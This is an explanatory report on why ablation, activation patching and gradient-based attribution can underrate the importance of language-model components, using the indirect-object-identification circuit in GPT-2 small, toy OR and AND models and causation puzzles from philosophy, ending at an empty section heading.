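# Why ablation and gradient methods underestimate the importance of language model components, and what this does to circuit discovery

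## How researchers measure what a component does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's parts compute its outputs. Researchers studying a language model usually ask which parts produce one behaviour, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence. They remove one part at a time, or replace its value with the one it had on another input, and score the part's importance by how much the model's output changes. On large models, they often estimate this change from a gradient instead of measuring it.

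Ablation and gradient methods can both give a low score to a component that matters a great deal. Researchers explain a behaviour using the components that score high, so their explanation can leave out important components that were scored too low. Most of the evidence for these errors comes from one worked example.

### A transformer adds things up

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a score to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Circuit studies most often use GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by today's standards.

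The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A *component* is any part of the model that contributes a term to this sum: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron.

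GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The label L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. At a given position, a head works as follows:

1. It computes a *query* vector from the residual stream at that position, and a *key* vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with a key is the *attention score* for the key's position.
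2. A softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The head computes a *value* vector at each position and averages these vectors, using the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position.

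When researchers write that a head "attends to" a token, they mean that the token's weight is large. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) strictly distinguishes "score" from "weight". The distinction matters because the weights always sum to one, so lowering one score raises the weights of all the other positions.

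Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. The layer multiplies the stream's vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector of the same size as the stream's. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron.

After the last layer, a normalisation step subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their overall size. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the stream into one number, or *logit*, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

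Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, a logit is very nearly a sum of their contributions. The dot product of one component's output with the unembedding vector for "Mary" is the component's *direct effect*, the amount it adds to the logit of "Mary" by itself. The sum is not exact because the normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales the contribution of every other. A component also has indirect effects, since later components take what it added as input. For example, a head in layer 7 may add nothing in the direction of any name and still determine which name a head in layer 9 copies.

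### One task, and a prompt that spoils it

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with single-token first names, places and objects. Three positions in these prompts matter in what follows: S1, the first mention of the subject (John); S2, the second mention; and END, the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

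They measured success mainly by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those other words. It also doesn't change when a component raises the logits of both names equally, as a component might if it responds to grammar that requires a person.

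To find out what a component contributes to this task, researchers need a second prompt on which the contribution is absent. They call the original prompt *clean* and the second one *corrupted*. Wang and colleagues built their corrupted prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same template, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They named these prompts the ABC distribution. No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer, but the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

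The choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses several corruptions of the IOI sentence. Reversing the order of the two names in the first clause changes the position of the correct answer but not the answer itself, while swapping the roles of giver and receiver changes the answer. Each comparison detects only components that respond to what differs between the two prompts, so neither would detect the parts of the model that recognise that a name comes next.

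### Swapping one activation

With a pair of prompts in hand, the basic experiment is *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activation of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored one, and let every later component compute its output afresh.
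4. Note the new logit difference. The loss compared with step 2 is the component's *noising effect*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Researchers can also do the reverse, running the model on the corrupted prompt but giving one component its clean activation. The resulting increase in logit difference is the *denoising effect*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and a component can score high in one and low in the other.

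*Ablation* is the general term for replacing a component's activation and rerunning the rest of the model. The replacement can be the activation from a corrupted prompt, as above, or zero, or an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues call ablations "knockouts" and mostly used the average activation over ABC prompts built from the same template.

In step 3, later components receive an altered residual stream and respond to it, so the measured effect combines the component's own contribution with the rest of the model's response to the swap. Wang and colleagues devised *path patching* to separate the two. They change one head's output, hold all other heads at their clean values, and let the change reach only a chosen destination. If the destination is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits, although the MLP layers in between still recompute.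 If the destination is the query of a later head, the result is the first head's influence on where the later head attends.

### Estimating the swap from a gradient

Activation patching requires one run of the model for each component and each pair of prompts. This takes little compute for 144 heads but far too much for neurons, since a researcher may want a score for every neuron at every position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

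*Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with an estimate. A gradient gives, for every activation in the model at once, the rate at which the logit difference would change if that activation moved slightly. Multiply the rate by the distance the activation would actually move, and the product approximates the effect of the swap:

estimated change = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the logit difference

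When the activation is a vector, both factors are vectors and the dot is their dot product. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient at the clean value is 0.2. The estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.4, so patching this neuron should reduce the logit difference by 0.4. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It is exact if the output changes linearly between the two activations, and less accurate the more the output curves between them.

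Scoring every component takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to obtain the gradients. In *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method, Nanda calculates that for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt this way takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching them one by one. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the denoising effect. Kramár and colleagues do the same calculation but take the gradient on the clean prompt, which estimates the noising effect.

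Nobody in this literature proposes relying on the estimates without checking them. Nanda found them decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as an entire residual stream, and recommends using the method to generate hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the size of the estimate, then run real activation patching from the top of the list down. This catches components whose estimates were too high. It is much less likely to catch those whose estimates were too low, because they are far down the list and the checking usually stops before reaching them. Nanda says that for an exploratory method, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one.

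### From scores to a circuit

A *circuit* is the subset of components, or of connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Working with connections (*edges*) shows more detail but leaves far more items to score. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) treats GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 nodes: the heads, the MLP layers, the token input and the logits. Every node feeds into all the later ones, and the query, key and value of a head count as separate inputs, so the graph has roughly 32,000 edges.

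The simplest way to find a circuit is edge attribution patching (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). Researchers score every edge by attribution patching and keep the *k* edges with the highest absolute scores. They then test this circuit by overwriting everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

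### The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits instead of ranking components and cutting the low-scoring ones. They used path patching to find the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. At each step they inspected where the heads attend and ran further experiments on what those heads write to the residual stream. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

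| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it, so that the token after S1 carries a trace of "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At S2, attend back to S1 and record that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Supply the same signal by another route: at S2, attend to the token after S1, which they find through the trace left there |
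| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry this signal from S2 to END, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little normally; take over part of the name movers' job when those are gone |

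The evidence is uneven across the table but strong for the name movers. Wang and colleagues fed each of them the representation of a name and checked whether that name came out among the five highest logits. It did more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from sentences in which one part of the signal was reversed. Reversing the information about where John first appeared took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave John the higher logit. Reversing only the information about which name to avoid lowered it only to 1.77. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the duplicate-token and induction heads less thoroughly. Only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, and the cut-off for counting a head as a backup was arbitrary.

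With all other attention heads knocked out, the IOI circuit still reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. The MLP layers stayed in place because the study concerned only attention heads. Even so, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, and it is the most common benchmark for automatic circuit-finding methods. One reason is that Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones, which revealed backup heads they would otherwise have missed.

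### What a low score leaves open

Wang and colleagues found backup heads by accident while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers, the heads that write the answer. They knocked out all three known name movers at once. The logit difference should have fallen sharply, but it fell by only 5%, because other heads had changed their output and made up most of the loss, an effect researchers now call self-repair.

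Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with their own prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. Measurements of single heads can mislead in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the name mover L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.58) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.29), so ranking heads by noising alone would make it look minor.

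The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but knocking out all eleven of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The layers may compensate for one another, or eleven modest losses may add up. Knocking out one layer at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

A low score may therefore mean that the component does nothing for the behaviour, or that it does a good deal and the rest of the model compensated for the disturbance. The backup heads are harder still to score, because they contribute little in the undisturbed model and become important only once the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score computed from those three quantities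 must rate them equally.

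## What an importance score should measure

An importance score can be too low only relative to the quantity it is supposed to measure. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head whose direct effect on the correct answer's logit is 0.5. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3 of the drop. The score of 0.2 underestimates the head's direct effect, but it correctly measures how much the output changes when the head is removed.

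Gradient scores estimate the result of a patching experiment, so running the experiment shows how far off they are. But when the experiment itself gives a low score to a component that seems important, the disagreement is about which quantity "importance" should refer to, not about whether the measurement was correct.

### Four quantities a score could match

| Quantity | What the researcher changes | What the rest of the model does | Question |
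|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | One component's term in the final sum | Every other component keeps its clean output | How much does this component add to the logit by itself? |
| Noising effect | One component gets its corrupted value | Runs on the clean prompt and responds to the change | How much is lost if this component alone goes? |
| Denoising effect | One component gets its clean value | Runs on the corrupted prompt and responds to the change | How much comes back if this component alone returns? |
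| Joint effect | Several components get their corrupted values together | Runs on the clean prompt and responds to the change | How much is lost if they all go? |

The direct effect describes the model as it normally runs, but it leaves out everything a component does through other components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that only attention heads carry information between token positions, so a component's output at an earlier position can't directly affect the prediction at the last one. The output of the IOI circuit's duplicate-token heads at S2 therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero on the answer, although the circuit depends on it.

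The direct effect also includes contributions that later components cancel. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is y = x + f, where x is one component's output and f is a later component's response to it. In the first case, f always equals −x, so y is zero whether or not x is present, although the direct effect of x is as large as x itself. In the second case, f is zero when x has its normal value and supplies that value when x is missing. Removing x still leaves y unchanged, but x is the sole source of the output in the intact model. The direct effect and the noising effect of x are the same in both cases, so a researcher must also look at how f responds to tell whether x is useless or essential.

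### Two toy models

Suppose a model's output y depends on two components with activations x₁ and x₂. Both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In the *OR model*, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either component alone can bring y to its maximum of 1. In the *AND model*, y = x₁ × x₂, so y is 1 only if both components are active.

Noising x₁ changes the input from (1, 1) to (0, 1). In the OR model y stays at 1, so the noising effect is 0. In the AND model y drops from 1 to 0, so the noising effect is 1. Denoising x₁ changes the input from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which raises y from 0 to 1 in the OR model and leaves it at 0 in the AND model. The same holds for x₂, because both models are symmetric in their two inputs. The table adds a third model that averages the inputs.

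| Model | Noising effect of each component | Denoising effect of each component | Joint effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: y = x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive: y = (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher who noises one component at a time in the OR model would conclude that neither matters, and would lose the whole output by discarding both. Denoising one at a time leads to the same mistake in the AND model. Scores can also be too high. Noising either component in the AND model removes the entire output, so the two scores add up to twice their joint effect. The single scores sum to the joint effect only in the additive model.

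The OR model also shows why a better gradient estimate would not be enough. At (1, 1) the output is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives each component a score of 0, which is its true noising effect. The gradient can also be zero when the true effect is not. Suppose a model has a single input, y = min(1, x), and x goes from 2 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the true noising effect is 1, so the estimate is wrong and a better approximation would fix it.

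Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyze circuits using the same three patterns. They show that noising and denoising can both recover all the inputs of an additive gate. Noising can also recover all the inputs of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, while denoising can do so for an OR gate but not for an AND gate. Some search methods remove components one after another without putting them back, so they keep one OR input, because once x₁ is gone, removing x₂ changes y from 1 to 0. Which input they keep depends on the search order.

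Running both the noising and denoising experiments and keeping any component that scores high in either can still miss important components when gates are stacked. Chen and colleagues combine the two directions in this way, but their analysis assumes that each gate feeds straight into the output. Take y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) × x₃, with all three activations at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising x₁ alone leaves y at 1 because x₂ is still active, and denoising x₁ alone leaves y at 0 because x₃ is still 0. The same is true of x₂, so both components score zero in both experiments, even though noising them together takes y from 1 to 0.

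### Reading the two patching directions

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore it.

Their example is a made-up two-layer model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" in response to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word destroys the answer, so noising finds every part. Denoising the neuron restores the answer because the clean run computed its activation from both words, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". In general, a clean activation from a late layer carries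 the results of all the clean computation before it.

A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies what Heimersheim and Nanda call a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together carry all the information the output needs. It doesn't show how earlier layers produced that information. A successful noising experiment shows that the noised component belongs to the circuit. Noising is better for finding components in series, such as a head that relies on an earlier head, because they tend to behave like an AND gate. Components in parallel, such as name movers and their backups, tend to behave like an OR gate, so denoising is better for finding them.

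Heimersheim and Nanda also advise matching the prompts to the purpose. For exploration, they suggest pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. Denoising typically detects too little and noising too much, and such pairs reduce both problems. To test a finished circuit, they recommend noising all the components outside it at once, using corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

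Real models rarely behave as cleanly as the gates. Backup heads usually compensate for only part of the loss, so noising the original head still has some effect, which Heimersheim and Nanda expect to be visible in most cases. But that effect may be too small to rank the head correctly.

### Two rock throwers, one bottle

Philosophers encountered this problem long before transformers existed. David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains in detail, starts from the idea behind ablation: one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. The philosopher Ned Hall raised a well-known difficulty with an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would be enough to shatter it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the shattering is *overdetermined*.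 If Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw *preempts* his. In both cases, the bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applied both cases to neural networks. Overdetermination corresponds to the OR model, in which two neurons each push a third close to the flat top of its response curve, so removing either one changes the third's output little. Preemption corresponds to backup heads.

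Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the primary component's lost effect. If it made up for all of it, the primary component would score zero too, as Suzy's throw does. The IOI circuit comes close to this, since other heads make up for nearly all of the lost effect when the name movers are removed.

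The evidence for simultaneous overdetermination is weaker than for the other case. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so each remains detectable. Edin and colleagues have since found something very similar to simultaneous overdetermination among attention scores, in every input they examined.

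Mueller also replies to two objections. The first is that researchers can tolerate missing a few components. Mueller answers that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case researchers would tend to miss whole classes of mechanism rather than a random few components. The second objection is that a bottle either breaks or doesn't, while effects in a network are matters of degree. Mueller replies that redundancy also makes measured effects small on a continuous scale, and that researchers make an all-or-nothing decision anyway when they choose a cut-off for including components in the circuit.

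Lewis's own repair was to trace causes through a chain of dependences. Suppose two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The victim would have died even without the first assassin, but once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. The same reasoning fails for the bottle because Billy's rock is in the air too, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about cases where the rocks strike together, and that such cases are poor tests of a theory. Philosophers therefore have no agreed verdict on the OR model that interpretability researchers could adopt.

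One component may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. For example, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Surviving depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit was made of *features*, which are patterns of activation that an auxiliary network extracts. One feature that promotes the next item in a sequence appeared in the circuit without any inputs, because the study had kept only what affected the final logits. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the logits, and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for lists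 of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. A component can be important for one outcome and unimportant for another, so a score means little unless the researcher specifies the outcome.

More recent work on causation handles preemption differently, by holding part of the situation fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw makes a difference. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this to the IOI circuit in *Slaying the Hydra*. They ablate a group of heads while pinning some later components to their clean values, so that those components can't compensate. With nothing pinned, the name movers as a group have a noising effect of 0.14 and the backups have 0.74. Averaged over many choices of what to pin, the effect is 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups, which reverses their order. This kind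 of conditional effect lies between two quantities in the first table, the noising effect (nothing pinned) and the direct effect (everything downstream pinned).

### How the two directions are related

Noising and denoising both switch a component between the same two activations. All that differs is what the rest of the model is doing at the time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in their work on multiple mediators, turn this observation into an identity. Write Y(rest, component) for the output when the rest of the model runs on one prompt and the component takes its activation from another. Then:

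noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Subtract the second line from the first and call the difference the *interaction*:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

It follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The new term, the interaction, is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the OR model the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because each component matters less when the other is active. In the AND model it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because each component matters only when the other is active. In the additive model it is zero.

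The name mover L9H9 shows how large the term can be in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with corrupted prompts from the ABC distribution, and found

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281.

Almost nine-tenths of the head's effect disappears when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, much as in the OR model. The interaction of −2.281 is with the rest of the model as a whole, so it doesn't identify which other components are responsible.

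Ranking heads by their denoising effects instead would miss other parts of the circuit. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have denoising effects close to zero, and nearly all of their noising effect is positive interaction. They help the model only when later heads can use their signal, as in the AND model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three factors: how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and the maximum size of the output's second derivative between those points. If any factor is zero, noising and denoising agree. They nearly agree when the prompts are very similar. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether a single word is singular or plural, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores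 for the heads of GPT-2 small is 0.996. For IOI with ABC prompts, it is 0.509.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 2001, defined it as what this report calls the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, in which the denoising effect is the "pure" indirect effect and "natural" refers to the noising effect.

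The identity also explains the dispute about importance. The total change in output between the two prompts is the sum of the component's denoising effect, the effect of restoring everything except the component, and the interaction. For x₁ in the OR model the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and in the AND model it is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The entire change in the AND model is interaction, so x₁ scores 1 under noising and 0 under denoising. No further measurement can decide which score is right, because the interaction is a joint effect of the component and the rest of the model.

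### Choosing the question

There is a good case for using the noising effect without correcting it for self-repair. It measures how the actual model behaves when one component is removed, including how other components compensate. The researcher doesn't have to decide which components to group together or hold fixed. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of deleting a single head needs this number, and correcting it would make the prediction worse.

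But this argument covers fewer practical cases than it may seem, because pruning a model usually means deleting many components at once, and the effects of noising components one at a time do not predict the result. In the OR model, an engineer who deleted both components because each had scored 0 would lose the whole output.

The case against the noising effect is stronger when the goal is to explain how a model works. McGrath and colleagues object that ranking components by the effect of removing them does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. The name movers do write "Mary" in the intact model, and whether other heads could have done so is a separate question. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the layer that produces the effect in the intact network is responsible for it, or the parts that step in after an ablation, and they leave the question open.

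Edin and colleagues borrow an analogy from Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot is fatal. If only one soldier is prevented from firing, the prisoner still dies, so testing them one at a time suggests that both are innocent. The prisoner survives only if both are prevented from firing.

Joint effects have problems too. There are many groups to test, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples, and larger models have far more. A large joint effect also doesn't show that every member of the group contributed. If we add a useless component to the two in the OR model, the joint effect of all three is still 1. Dividing the credit among the members requires a further experiment or assumption.

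Edin and colleagues designed their gradient method to approximate the joint effect of several attention scores, but they write that whether to estimate the joint or the individual effect "depends on the causal question being asked". The joint effect is the right target if a change to the model would alter several interacting scores together, and the individual effect is right if it would alter only one. It is hard to know which case applies to a change in an early layer, because the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. Their method assumes that every change reaches all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive and expect to fail for some inputs and models. If a change reaches only one of several redundant scores, the method will overstate the change's effect.

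Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. This takes one patched run in each direction for every component. A large interaction indicates that the component's importance depends on whether it is measured by noising or denoising. A small one is less informative, because joint effects contain additional terms for combinations of components, which measurements of single components cannot reveal. In the stacked example above, x₁ has noising and denoising effects of 0, and therefore an interaction of 0, but the output still collapses when x₁ and x₂ are removed together.

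## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

Ablating a component always replaces its activation with some value. Removing its term from the residual stream's sum is the same as setting that term to zero, and later layers compute with the zero as they would with any other number. Ablating the same head with two different replacements can give very different importance scores, and either score can be too high or too low.

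### Five replacements

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The loss when the component adds nothing at all |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | The loss when its output stops varying with the prompt |
| Resample | Its activation on a random other prompt from the task | The loss when its output belongs to an unrelated example |
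| Counterfactual | Its activation on a corrupted prompt paired with the current one | The loss when it no longer carries what differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The smallest possible loss without information from the component |

Counterfactual ablation is the noising experiment under another name, so its score is the noising effect.

Zero ablation needs no other prompts, and it most closely matches deleting a head. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that adds the same vector on every prompt therefore scores zero under mean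 ablation, but it can score high under zero ablation if later layers rely on that vector.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two methods cause. These drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Circuit studies of GPT-2 therefore can't treat the two ablations as interchangeable.

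*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a mathematical justification for mean ablation. If the rest of the model responded linearly to the component, the mean would be the constant that keeps the output closest to its original value, measured by squared error. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor substitute. The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues' ABC average, for instance, preserved whatever a head contributes because of the sentence template. Li and Janson found a subtler problem with averaging separately at each token position. Only the longest prompt in the set reaches the last position, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation, and ablation leaves it unchanged. They avoided this by averaging the late positions together.

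Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one the component actually produces on another sentence. If the two sentences have different structures, the activation at a name may be replaced with the activation at a comma. Li and Janson found that resampling does relatively little damage on the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the greater-than prompts share one template. Resampling does much more damage on IOI, which has many templates.

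Counterfactual ablation avoids most of this mismatch because the paired prompts differ in only a few tokens. But not every behaviour allows such pairs. To study negation, a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with a version that contains "not", but the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Li and Janson find the same difficulty with misspelled words and the order of instructions in a set of directions.

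### Deleting information and inserting it

According to Li and Janson, replacing an activation can harm the output in two ways. It deletes the information the activation carried about the prompt, which is the loss they want an importance score to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. The model may then treat the prompt as a different one, or later layers may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and respond incoherently.

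Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels. It relies entirely on one component and always gives the right label a probability of 1. Without any information from that component, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The correct information is missing in both cases, so all of the additional loss comes from the false signal.

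Optimal ablation is meant to keep this additional loss as small as possible. For a replacement value *a*, define

loss(*a*) = average over prompts of D(full model's output, output with the component set to *a*)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. The optimal constant *a*\* is the value that minimises loss(*a*). No formula gives *a*\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

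Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than *a*\*. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected loss is an average of loss(*a*) over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum. The result covers zero, mean and resample ablation. Since *a*\* is the same for every prompt, it gives later layers no information about the current one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above loss(*a*\*) under these methods to spoofing. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement varies with the prompt and can still carry useful information about it.

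They then applied each method to the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI:

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

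By this account, nearly nine-tenths of the median component's zero-ablation score is damage caused by the zero value itself. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give almost the same score for the median component, but their average scores differ more than eightfold, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

Li and Janson find further support in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation of everything outside the circuit, search algorithms found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% lower loss than the hand-built one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. If the hand-built circuit contains the important components, spoofing by the excluded components probably explains the larger gaps.

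Optimal ablation can also make scores too low. Li and Janson acknowledge that the fitted constant may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy wastes capacity. The backup name movers, which occur in the task they tested, are evidence against this argument.

Optimal ablation removes the error caused by a badly chosen replacement, but it can't detect a component whose information is also available elsewhere. The toy models from the previous section show this more general limit. Suppose half the prompts set both x₁ and x₂ to 1 and the other half set both to 0. In the OR model, fixing x₁ at 0 leaves every output correct, because x₂ still varies with the prompt. In the AND model, fixing x₁ at 1 does the same. Each component therefore scores zero under optimal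 ablation in both models, whereas noising at least detects the components of the AND model.

### States that no prompt produces

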